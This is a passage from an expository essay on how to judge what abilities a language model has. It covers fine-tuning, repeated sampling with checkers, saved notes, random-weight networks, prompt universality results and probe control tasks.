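They count only the first two as elicitation. Teaching a model to answer politely would usually be demonstration-covered elicitation. The network-colouring puzzles were tail reweighting, because the starting model could solve them all within 2,048 attempts.

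Barriers arise because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof once in 10 billion attempts, so reward training on final answers would have nothing to reinforce. If a program could check every step and let the model retry from the last correct one, the model would need about 10 tries per step, or 100 in total. Its chance of getting each step right would not change, but it could now reach complete proofs, and training could make them common. The warm-up for the string functions similarly turned a nearly hopeless task into one the model solved 40% of the time.

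The unsupported regime is only a limiting case, because a language model gives almost any text some probability.

The choice between demonstrations and rewards doesn't determine whether training uncovers an ability or creates one. If reward training beats ordinary demonstrations, it may be because the rewards selected rare successes that the demonstrations didn't include. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reward training with training on the model's own successful answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this in their symbol task. Training on successful answers worked well at first and then levelled off, because the model also learned many invalid shortcuts that happened to lead to the right result. Reward training concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse, so its advantage in that task didn't come just from selecting successes.

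### Damage done by fine-tuning

Trained models also fail some questions that the original models could answer. So when researchers use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities, a failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model lacked the ability.

Training can damage a model's ability in the subject it was meant to improve. Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, with demonstrations and with rewards. The base model solved 63.2% of the 272 problems in Minerva within 256 attempts at each. Training with demonstrations raised this to 66.9% and training with rewards lowered it to 55.2%, although the reward-trained model did better on single attempts. Even the demonstration-trained model failed on 18 problems that the base model had solved, though it solved 28 that the base model had not.

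Losses can also build up as training continues. In another of their experiments, the number of olympiad problems that a small model had lost rose from 22 after 30 steps of reward training to 61 after 300, while the number it had gained fell from 13 to 5. A tester who kept only the final weights would miss some abilities that earlier checkpoints had.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a copy of a model to find out how well the model can translate contracts. The copy scores 30%, but the original scores 45% with a good prompt. The 30% shows only that this fine-tuning was a poor way to bring out the skill. The tester can still run the original, so the estimate of its ability should be at least 45%.

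A loss also doesn't prove that training erased the ability. Wu and colleagues took AIME and olympiad problems that the ProRL model could no longer solve and gave it solutions written by other models. It assigned these solutions lower probabilities than the starting model did. In one comparison, the typical probability of each token fell from about 59% to 47%, which makes a solution of thousands of tokens enormously less likely. But a better prompt or a little retraining might still bring the solutions back, just as subtracting a shift brought back facts that Palit and colleagues' model seemed to have lost.

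### What would count as creation

On the fixed-property view, training creates an ability if the new weights contain it and the old ones did not. Distillation is a good candidate, because solutions from a stronger model can supply new methods. If the base model solves a problem with sound reasoning even once in 1,000 attempts, that counts against the claim that training created the ability. But the 48 questions that only the ProRL model solved are not enough to establish that claim, since a better prompt might have helped the starting model solve them too. The string functions are harder to classify, because the weights already held both functions and a pretrained model has probably learned to carry out one instruction after another in other settings. A defender of this view has to decide whether a model that can do each step, and can follow steps in general, already has the ability to combine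 them.

On the relative view, the question has a definite answer once the tester states the permitted help and the budget. Relative to a fixed prompt and the number of attempts Wu and colleagues allowed, training created an ability to solve the 48 questions and destroyed an ability to solve the 175. The answer is still uncertain in practice, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could have a success rate of up to about 0.04%. But if the permitted help includes the reward training itself, the starting model already had the ability to solve the 48, because that training was enough to bring it out. So fine-tuning cannot create an ability relative to a class of interventions that includes it.

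On one view, how far fine-tuning creates an ability depends on how much information the training had to supply. Marking an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit, while a long solution from a stronger model can supply thousands. An initial rise in excess description length per example would suggest that training taught the ability, but none of these studies of reward training measured this.

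This view also changes how much a success at large k shows about the base model. Picking out the one correct answer among 1,024 attempts takes 10 bits. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so writing it down also takes about 10 bits, and the base model's attempts haven't reduced the information needed. But a program that passes all its tests might take thousands of bits to write down. If a base model produces one in 1,024 attempts, 10 bits are enough to pick it out, and the weights must have supplied nearly all the rest.

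## Whether the ability belongs to a session, the weights or a larger system

Suppose 1,024 copies of a model attempt a programming problem, and one writes a program that passes every test. The ability to solve the problem might belong to the session that succeeded, to the checkpoint that all the copies share, or to the combination of all the copies and the tests that picked out the answer. An examiner never faces this choice with a child, because the same child hears the lesson, remembers it and takes the next test.

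### Four candidates for the learner

The learner could be a single session or the checkpoint from which every session starts. It could also be a larger system that combines the checkpoint with tools, such as web search, and stored notes from earlier work. Many copies of a checkpoint can also work at the same time, and a user can treat them as one problem-solver.

Suppose a bank uses a model to serve customers, and an employee tells the model in one conversation that closing a joint account takes two signatures. The table shows which candidates could then apply the rule.

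| What happens to the rule | That session | The checkpoint | The checkpoint with its notes | Copies serving other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saves it | Yes | No | No | No |
| A program saves it in notes that all copies can read | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developers train it into a new checkpoint | Yes | Only the new one | Only with the new checkpoint | Only those running the new checkpoint |

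"It learned the rule" is therefore true of the session in every row, but true of the original checkpoint in none.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions while asking which part of such a system, if any, could have a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model. One of his reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*, is that a model doesn't change during a conversation, while its instances do. A company can also switch models during a conversation, so one session may involve two checkpoints.

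Beckmann and Butlin also discuss Jonathan Birch's objection that nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript and the similarity of the weights. They reply that the model stores internal results for each token and uses them later. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the computation at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to the hundred tokens before it. The dispute matters less for questions about ability than for questions about minds, because a computer can recompute the stored results from the transcript and the weights. Anyone who keeps both can therefore resume the session with everything the model had learned in it.

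*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) holds that speakers discussing a model's self can legitimately shift between meaning the abstract model and meaning a single conversation. That shift is riskier in a claim about ability, because if the bank's manager hears that "the model" has learned the rule about signatures, she may expect the next customer's session to apply it.

### How many problems a set of copies can solve

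A set of copies can solve many problems that a single copy usually fails. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite collection with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On competitive programming problems, a small Google model's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia models solved none of those problems even with 10,000 attempts.

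Coverage often grew steadily as the number of attempts rose over several orders of magnitude, because problems differ so much in difficulty. A problem that a model solves once in ten attempts soon adds to coverage, while one that it solves once in a thousand may take thousands of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a Llama model solves problems from the MATH collection in 27% of its attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

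Coverage stops growing when no such problems are left. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a collection of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run, 39% within four, 45% within 16 and 46% within 32. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses can't explain much of this. Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would level off below 50% with further runs. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

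That ceiling belonged to one checkpoint and its set-up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model solved 38% of the hardest tier within ten runs, including a problem that no model had solved before, and newer models have since done better. Tools can also raise the ceiling. Within 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 49% of the problems in the earlier comparison, including 14 that no other system had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent had. The ability to solve those 14 therefore seems to belong to the checkpoint with its tools.

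### Picking out the correct attempt

Researchers who measure coverage have an answer key, but users usually need some other way to recognise a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues found that a Llama model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they chose one answer without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

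Iyengar derives a formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer when a checker accepts or rejects each attempt and the user picks an accepted one at random. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N attempts, the chance of success is

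(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. The fraction a / s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and extra attempts don't change it. The table shows the result for a model that is right 10% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
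|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

On a harder problem, which the model gets right 1% of the time, success with the same checker levels off at 15%, even though 1,000 attempts almost certainly include a correct answer. Most of the answers the checker lets through are wrong because the model produces so many more wrong answers than correct ones.

A majority vote needs no checker, but more attempts can make its result worse. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts almost certainly fails. Asking several models to judge each answer doesn't always help either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one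 mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also found this gap. For 79% of the 186 problems that a model missed when it always took the most probable token, at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct. But a selection method closed only 29% of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection on one set of hard problems, and 13% on another.

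Selection is easiest when a program can check the answer completely. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 unsolved mathematics problems stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. If one copy in a million found a proof, the program could identify it even though no person knew the answer. On such problems, a set of copies with a proof checker can have a usable ability that a single session almost always lacks. Without a checker, the same copies may produce a correct answer that nobody recognises.

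### Copies that exchange notes

The copies in these experiments never see each other's work, since each attempt in repeated sampling runs without access to what the others have found (*BatchParScale*, 2026). This makes them well suited to parallel testing, but they can't build on each other's results.

Sharing lets one copy of a model use another's experience. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compares ten agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) with one agent working alone. The ten agents each worked through the same 50 questions in different orders and shared records of their successes and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 0.62 after 50 questions per agent. The single agent worked through the same 50 questions ten times. Sharing therefore saved each agent most of the trial and error, although the group attempted 500 questions in total,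 as many as the single agent.

Seeing earlier work can also limit a model's later attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that separate attempts give better results than successive attempts in the same context. The main reason appears to be that a model copies patterns from its earlier solutions and explores fewer new ones. Isolated copies may therefore be better for a problem that needs an unusual idea, while copies that communicate may be better when a lesson from one task applies to the next.

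### How saved notes improve a frozen model

Notes can also pass information from one session to a later one. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a cycle of reading, acting and writing. When a task arrives, the program finds relevant notes and puts them in the context. The model uses them to attempt the task, then adds a lesson or revises an old one based on the result. Its weights stay the same, but the next session begins with different text and so can produce different answers.

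*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such a cycle on 97 simulated customer requests to a bank. A request counted as solved if the bank's records were correct at the end of the conversation. Each agent started with no notes, attempted every request four times, and could always search about 700 bank policy documents. Under one condition, the agent found out after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. Under another, it also got the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

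| Model | No notes | Notes from success or failure | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

On the first attempt, each model did about as well with an empty set of notes as with no notes. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 requests, up from 9, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48, up from 26. Agents without notes showed no such improvement.

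The notes also worked for a different model, so part of what each system had learned was evidently in the text. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the requests with Claude's notes, more than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.4% with Mistral's notes, compared with 24.8% without any.

The agents may mostly have saved answers to requests they would meet again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the notes were general rules about what to do in a given situation, and that the simulated customer phrased things differently each time. But their data suggest that the rules helped mainly with requests the agents had already tried. The agents tried every request once before repeating any, so for requests late in the list they could draw on notes from most of the others. First attempts still succeeded no more often than they did without notes. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the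 memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports that notes helped a GPT-4.1 agent on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps. The agent solved 64.3% of complete scenarios with notes and 50.0% without them. Among the hardest scenarios, it solved 47.6% with notes and 19.1% without them. The paper credits the gain to the memory layer, not the agent, because the model and its reasoning loop stayed the same.

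In some systems, developers train a second model to manage the notes. *From Player to Master* (2026) uses a frozen model to play games and another model to write advice for it. In one game, the player scored −1.36 without notes, −0.23 with notes from an untrained writer, and 2.03 after reward training of the writer. In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) used two small trained models to run a shared store of experience, which raised the average scores of four agent set-ups by 1.7 to 4.9 points. The models that solved the tasks were frozen, but the systems around them included newly trained weights as well as new notes.

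### Notes that make a model worse

A model's notes to itself can also make it perform worse. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied playbooks, which are collections of lessons that an agent writes after its tasks and reads before later ones. On text-based household tasks, one playbook raised a Qwen model's success rate from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld, another playbook lowered the same model's score by 69.6 points compared with using no playbook.

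Pham and colleagues had the model write three playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks in different orders. It scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with these playbooks and 78.4 without one, so chance had a large effect on the result. The weights were identical in all three systems, but a tester who saw only one could conclude that experience had helped the model or that it had badly harmed it.

The model's ratings of its own notes were unreliable. One rule in the notes told it to always give an answer when finishing a task, although many tasks called for none. With rules like this in the context, the model wrongly gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. Yet when it reviewed its work, it marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

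Pham and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the notes. They divided each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and included each block at random in half of the practice tasks. They estimated a block's effect by comparing success with and without it, averaged over the other blocks present. They then kept the helpful blocks and used fresh practice tasks to choose among the shortened playbooks, the full ones and no playbook. Across two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks, average success was 66.9% with this method, 55.5% with full playbooks and 54.1% with no playbook.

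### Moving a context into the weights

Developers can also move the effect of a context into the weights through context distillation, which Ye and colleagues used in the experiment with safety prompts. This method trains a copy of the model to answer without a prompt the way the original answers with it. The copy is a new checkpoint that keeps the effect in every session started from it, and the original checkpoint is unchanged.

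In test-time training, a program briefly trains a model on material related to the user's request before the model answers. If the program then discards the changes to the weights, the gain ends with the session, as it would with a prompt. The small set of numbers that Charakorn and colleagues add to a model can likewise be removed after the session or left in place. A model that updates itself in use would keep the changes and build on them, so its users would encounter a series of checkpoints under one name.

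Most deployed agents do not update their weights this way. *Memento-Skills* attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated updates, and Tablan and colleagues add that every update can damage earlier abilities and needs new safety tests. Saved notes avoid retraining. The memory layer in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* runs unmodified with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Context distillation is harder to observe from outside because developers can apply it before they release a model.

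### How much a fixed state has to store

However a system keeps a lesson, it needs somewhere to store it. Chlon and Huang prove a lower limit on the amount. Suppose a model reads a context D and answers a list of questions. A fixed state S, such as fine-tuned weights or a compressed version of the context, then has to reproduce those answers without D. If Ŷ stands for the model's answers with the context, then

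total mismatch ≥ I(Ŷ; D) − I(D; S)

The mismatch is the KL divergence between the answers from the context and the answers from the state, summed over all the questions. I(Ŷ; D) is the information the answers contain about the context, and I(D; S) is the information the state contains about the context. To reproduce the answers to within ε bits in total, the state must store at least I(Ŷ; D) − ε bits about the context.

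Suppose a price list covers 100 products, and each price is equally likely to be any of 16 values. Each price contains four bits, so a model that reads the list and answers every question correctly gives 400 bits of information about it. A state that stores only 250 bits about the list falls at least 150 bits short, an average of 1.5 per product. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits, so they could perfectly replace a list of at most 52 products.

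The limit depends on how much the context affects the answers, not on the context's length. Chlon and Huang tested GPT-2 with 4,096 possible tables of facts. Identifying the table the model read takes 12 bits, but the model's answers contained only 5.14 bits of information about it, so a state could reproduce the answers without storing every fact.

The tester also has to specify which other contexts were possible. A hint about which of two answer formats to use contains at most one bit. As with Deeb and Roger's definition, a method such as long division has no obvious alternative, so the theorem sets no useful minimum for methods. The theorem is most informative about facts that could have been different, such as prices or the words of an unfamiliar language.

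For those facts, the result helps to decide which candidate has learned. If a system answers new questions about the price list next week, its notes, its weights or some other store must hold at least the required number of bits. A frozen checkpoint has gained none of those bits. Chlon and Huang also point out that full fine-tuning stores new material in the same weights that hold everything from pretraining, so both share a fixed capacity. A notes file can keep growing, but the model can read only as much of it at once as fits in its context.

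### Whether persistent memory restores the human retest

Saved notes make possible part of the retest that psychologists use with people, but only for the checkpoint together with its notes. This system can have a lesson on Monday and take a test on Friday without the teacher. If it does better, a change in the system has lasted, as it would in a child. The checkpoint itself is still getting help on Friday, because the notes are in its context. The original session has ended by then, and other copies of the checkpoint improve only if they can read the notes.

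Retesting the whole system still differs from retesting a child, because notes stay on file until a person or program changes them. A delay before the retest therefore doesn't separate temporary effects from lasting ones. The system can still fail a task it solved before. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, Mistral Large with notes from corrections solved a request again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The model may not have found the right note or may have misapplied it, and its answers also vary by chance.

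A person or program can also restore yesterday's notes or give different notes to identical copies, so the system still doesn't have a single history as a child does. A model that updates its own weights would come closer to having one if its operator deleted every earlier version, because the operator could then retest it only in its latest state.

As with fine-tuning, a lasting gain doesn't show whether the help revealed an ability or built one. A tester can include each block of notes at random, as Pham and colleagues did, to find out which blocks the gain depends on. An examiner can't do this with a child, because a single lesson can't be removed once the child has learned it. The tester can also test the system on tasks that its notes don't cover, to find out whether the gain goes beyond saved answers.

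### Whether notes make ability too cheap

Crediting a system with whatever is in its notes might make ability too easy to acquire. Given a file with the answers to every question in an examination, almost any model would count as an expert on that examination. Tools raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one very hard mathematics problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The system did solve the problem, but this is weak evidence that it could have done the work it skipped.

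People, however, get credit for many skills that depend on tools. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet can still prepare accounts, and a pharmacist who checks doses in a reference book can still dispense medicine safely. Neither has to work from memory. It would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard only because it relies on a text file.

The comparison supports crediting the whole system, though not for every success. We credit the pharmacist because she can find the right entry for a new patient and notice when it doesn't apply. A pupil who copies from an answer key can do neither, so we don't say that he can do algebra, even if he always has the key with him. Likewise, a system with notes has an ability to the extent that it can handle new cases, but most of the evidence from Tablan and colleagues comes from requests the system had already seen.

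Their exchange of notes does show that success depends on the model reading the notes as well as on what the notes say. There were 49 requests that Mistral Large never solved without notes but that Claude Sonnet 5 had solved while writing its own. With Claude's notes, Mistral Large succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at them. The notes supplied something it had lacked, but a model couldn't reliably succeed just by copying them.

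## Where to draw the limit on permitted help

A tester who lets a model use notes, tools and further training has to limit that help. With enough help, almost any network can do almost any task, so we learn nothing about a particular model from its success. For example, even a network with random weights can pass a medical examination if a program may look up stored answers.

This triviality problem affects all three views of latent ability. On the fixed-property view, the tester has to show that the help didn't supply the ability. On the relative view, every checkpoint has every ability relative to a wide enough class of interventions. On the price view, a long enough program can replace the weights altogether. Researchers have found that much less extreme help can produce abilities in networks with no relevant training.

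### Networks with random weights

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output layers of small transformers. The input layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer turns the final result into a probability for each possible next token. The blocks in between normally do most of the computation, but Zhong and Andreas set their weights to random numbers and froze them. They trained a new pair of input and output layers for each of four tasks.

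One task was addition that wraps around to 0 after 198, so 150 + 60 is 11. The others were finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a list, adding two ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. The table shows the median accuracy over ten runs. The width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token.

| Task | Random blocks, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random blocks, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
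|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 198 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balancing brackets | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithms are present in transformers before any training. They argue that a wide random network already contains many small computations, and that training the outer layers finds an encoding of the problem that uses a suitable one. In the first addition task, for example, the trained input layer arranged the numbers in a circle, as fully trained networks do.

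However, the trained layers may contain more than an encoding. The brackets task has only four tokens, so at width 1,024 the input and output tables for these tokens hold 8,192 numbers. Training those numbers was enough for a perfect score. At 16 bits each, they take up about 131,000 bits, while a Python program that counts opening and closing brackets needs fewer than 100 characters, or 800 bits. The help was therefore over 160 times as long as a complete solution. If we measure the random weights' information about this task by how much they shorten the help needed, they contain at most 800 bits, because a program needs no more than that without them.

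The result also depends on which parts the tester may train. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer on the first addition task, the network got 47.9% of its training examples right but only 0.4% of new ones, about what guessing would get. When they also trained the input table, it got all the new ones right.

This method is not an easier way to build a useful language model, because it needs a separate round of training for every task and random blocks are poor at storing facts. In one test, a fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5% of arbitrary pairings, while one with random blocks memorised 4.5%. When trained on children's stories, a network with random blocks and about 10 million trained parameters predicted the next word about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense, such as "Max saw a loud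 noise coming from the tower."

### Prompts that can produce almost any function

Even without any training, a prompt can produce a very wide range of behaviour in a suitable network. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can approximate any continuous function. The weights stay the same for every function, and only the prefix in front of the input changes. This prefix is made up of lists of numbers that don't have to correspond to words.

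Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, sets out how the construction works. Each item in the prefix combines a sample input, pₖ, with the correct output for it, f(pₖ). For a new input x, the head computes a weighted average of the stored outputs:

output(x) = Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) f(pₖ) / Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩)

The term ⟨x, pₖ⟩ increases as x gets closer to the sample input, and λ controls how quickly a sample's influence falls with distance. The prefix is in effect a table of answers, and the head blends the nearest entries.

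Suppose the function is squaring a number, and the prefix includes the squares of 2 and 3. Such a network would estimate the square of 2.5 by averaging 4 and 9, which gives 6.5, when the correct answer is 6.25. If the prefix instead included the squares of 2.4 and 2.6, the answer would be 6.26. A longer prefix with more squares gives a more accurate answer, though the network never multiplies 2.5 by itself. The theorem uses points on a sphere rather than a number line, but the principle is the same.

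The proof needs weights that Petrov chose by hand, and he considers it unlikely that training on real data would produce them. The prefix may also have to be impossibly long. In the smallest case his theorem covers, an eight-dimensional sphere, halving the permitted error multiplies his bound on the prefix length by about 6 × 10¹¹³. If someone trained the weights instead, halving the error would multiply the number of trained parameters by only 256, by the usual estimate. Petrov notes that a better proof might lower his bound on the prefix length.

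Prompting can also make one transformer into a general-purpose computer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, and that doesn't mean a new laptop can already do a company's payroll just because someone could write the software.

Special weights are not always necessary. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. With almost any random weights, each function in a broad class (roughly, those without sudden jumps) has a prompt that makes the network approximate it. The prompt makes the attention layer work like a standard statistical method that averages nearby examples.

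Hsu and Lai's bound is also much weaker. For fairly smooth functions in eight dimensions, halving the bound on the error takes about 32 times as many examples. Their method requires knowing the network's exact weights and solving a system of equations for every new function. The resulting prompt is again a set of numbers that no user could type, so the method can't be used to improve a chatbot by rewording a question. It also requires examples of the correct outputs, so the person who built the prompt supplies most of the information about the function that the network appears to contain.

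### The same dispute about probes

Researchers faced this problem earlier with probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activity preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that theoretical work has found that a transformer's internal activity does preserve everything in the input. A probe's success could therefore mean either that the model had worked out the answer or that the probe had learned to work it out.

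To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a random label from the same 45 categories, so "dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so Hewitt and Liang attribute any success on the control task to the probe memorising them. They call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

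| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes looked equally good on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well. On a second task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a probe of that size did slightly better on random labels than on real ones.

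The control can also show an effect of training that accuracy alone would hide. A linear probe was about as accurate on the activity of an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the untrained network making individual words easy to recognise, so that the probe can memorise a label for each one. The probe on ELMo had to rely more on what the model had learned about language.

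Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers, a comparison that would suit the fixed-property view. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as their materials.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because a probe's score on random labels depends partly on the model. A probe can memorise a label for "dog" only if the model's activity shows that the word is "dog". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

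A control also has to test for the particular shortcut the tester is worried about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents random labels as a baseline, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a different control. Its probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when researchers inserted them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

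### A matching control for claims about ability

A tester can apply this idea to hints, prompts and fine-tuning by giving the same help to a network that should lack the ability. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on 200 solved chemistry problems and its score on new problems rises from 20% to 80%. They then repeat the training on two other networks and get these hypothetical results.

| Network | Before training | After training |
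|---|---|---|
| The model under test | 20% | 80% |
| A weaker model that reads English but knows little chemistry | 20% | 35% |
| A network with random weights | 0% | 2% |

The random network shows that the 200 problems are not enough on their own. But it can't read the questions, so it would fail whether or not the chemistry was hard. The weaker model is more informative. It gained 15 points from the same training, so the other 45 points must depend on some difference between the two models' weights.

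That difference might come from stored knowledge of chemistry or just from a greater ability to learn. To find out, the researchers could fine-tune a fresh copy of the stronger model on 200 problems from an invented chemistry with arbitrary rules. If it learned these as quickly as the real chemistry, it may not have known much real chemistry beforehand. If it learned them much more slowly, and the invented rules were no harder, that would support the claim that the original training drew on something already in the weights.

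Vergara-Browne and colleagues' comparison of random and pretrained checkpoints is a control of this kind. On the mathematics problems, the random weights were almost useless. But on the IFEval requests, the best score with a random version of Olmo3-7B was 26.6%, against 68.5% for the pretrained one. Perhaps meaningless text can satisfy some of the rules, such as using only lowercase letters. Without the random network, a tester might credit pretraining with the whole 68.5%, when it added about 42 points.

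It isn't always clear what counts as giving two networks the same help. A tester can give both the same ordinary prompt. But a prompt that Hsu and Lai construct for one random network depends on that network's exact weights, so it would be useless in another. For help like this, the tester has to repeat the search for each network with the same budget.

Too much help can also hide a real difference. At width 1,024, random and fully trained transformers both scored 100% on the addition tasks, so subtracting one score from the other would suggest that training contributed nothing. At width 16, the difference was obvious. Hewitt and Liang describe a similar result by Zhang and Bowman in 2018. Probes did almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, but when the probes were given fewer examples, they did clearly better on the trained networks. A control can therefore show how much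 the weights contribute at a given level of help, but the tester still has to choose the level.

### Looking for a cut-off in the mathematics

One possible limit is the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model, because longer help could do the task without using the model at all. This limit would exclude the trained layers in the brackets task if the tester counted them at full size. But nobody knows the shortest program for solving school mathematics problems, and help just below the limit could still supply almost everything the task requires.

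Another possibility is to set the limit where further help no longer improves the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results make this look unpromising. On the same mathematics problems, Olmo3-7B reached its best score with about 5 million bits of help, while SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion. That is enough to replace all of SmolLM3's weights, so this limit would not avoid the triviality problem.

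A tester might instead restrict the kind of help, for example by allowing only linear probes or training only a model's last layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only the knowledge that such simple methods can find, and Hewitt and Liang's results support them. Linear and closely related probes were the most selective, but neural network probes were more accurate at finding grammatical connections, even after being adjusted to limit memorising. The simpler probes apparently missed some of what ELMo represented about sentence structure.

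Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% accuracy should count as a superficial change, but they find no principled answer and report the whole curve of accuracy against program length. That curve may not contain a boundary, just as a list of everyone's height doesn't show the height at which people become tall.

### Letting the purpose set the limit

Most people who test a model have a decision to make, and that decision often determines which help is relevant. The table gives three invented cases.

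| Question | Help to permit | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Should a clinic use the model to summarise letters? | The prompt and reference texts the clinic will use | The clinic's present method |
| Should a company publish the model's weights? | Prompts, tools and fine-tuning that a capable attacker could afford | The same attacker with a model that is already public |
| Did the model learn chemistry in pretraining? | Help that contains no chemistry | A similar model trained without chemistry texts |

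The same checkpoint could be too unreliable for the clinic and still too dangerous to publish. The clinic uses a fixed prompt and needs nearly every summary to be right, while an attacker can retrain the model and may need only one success.

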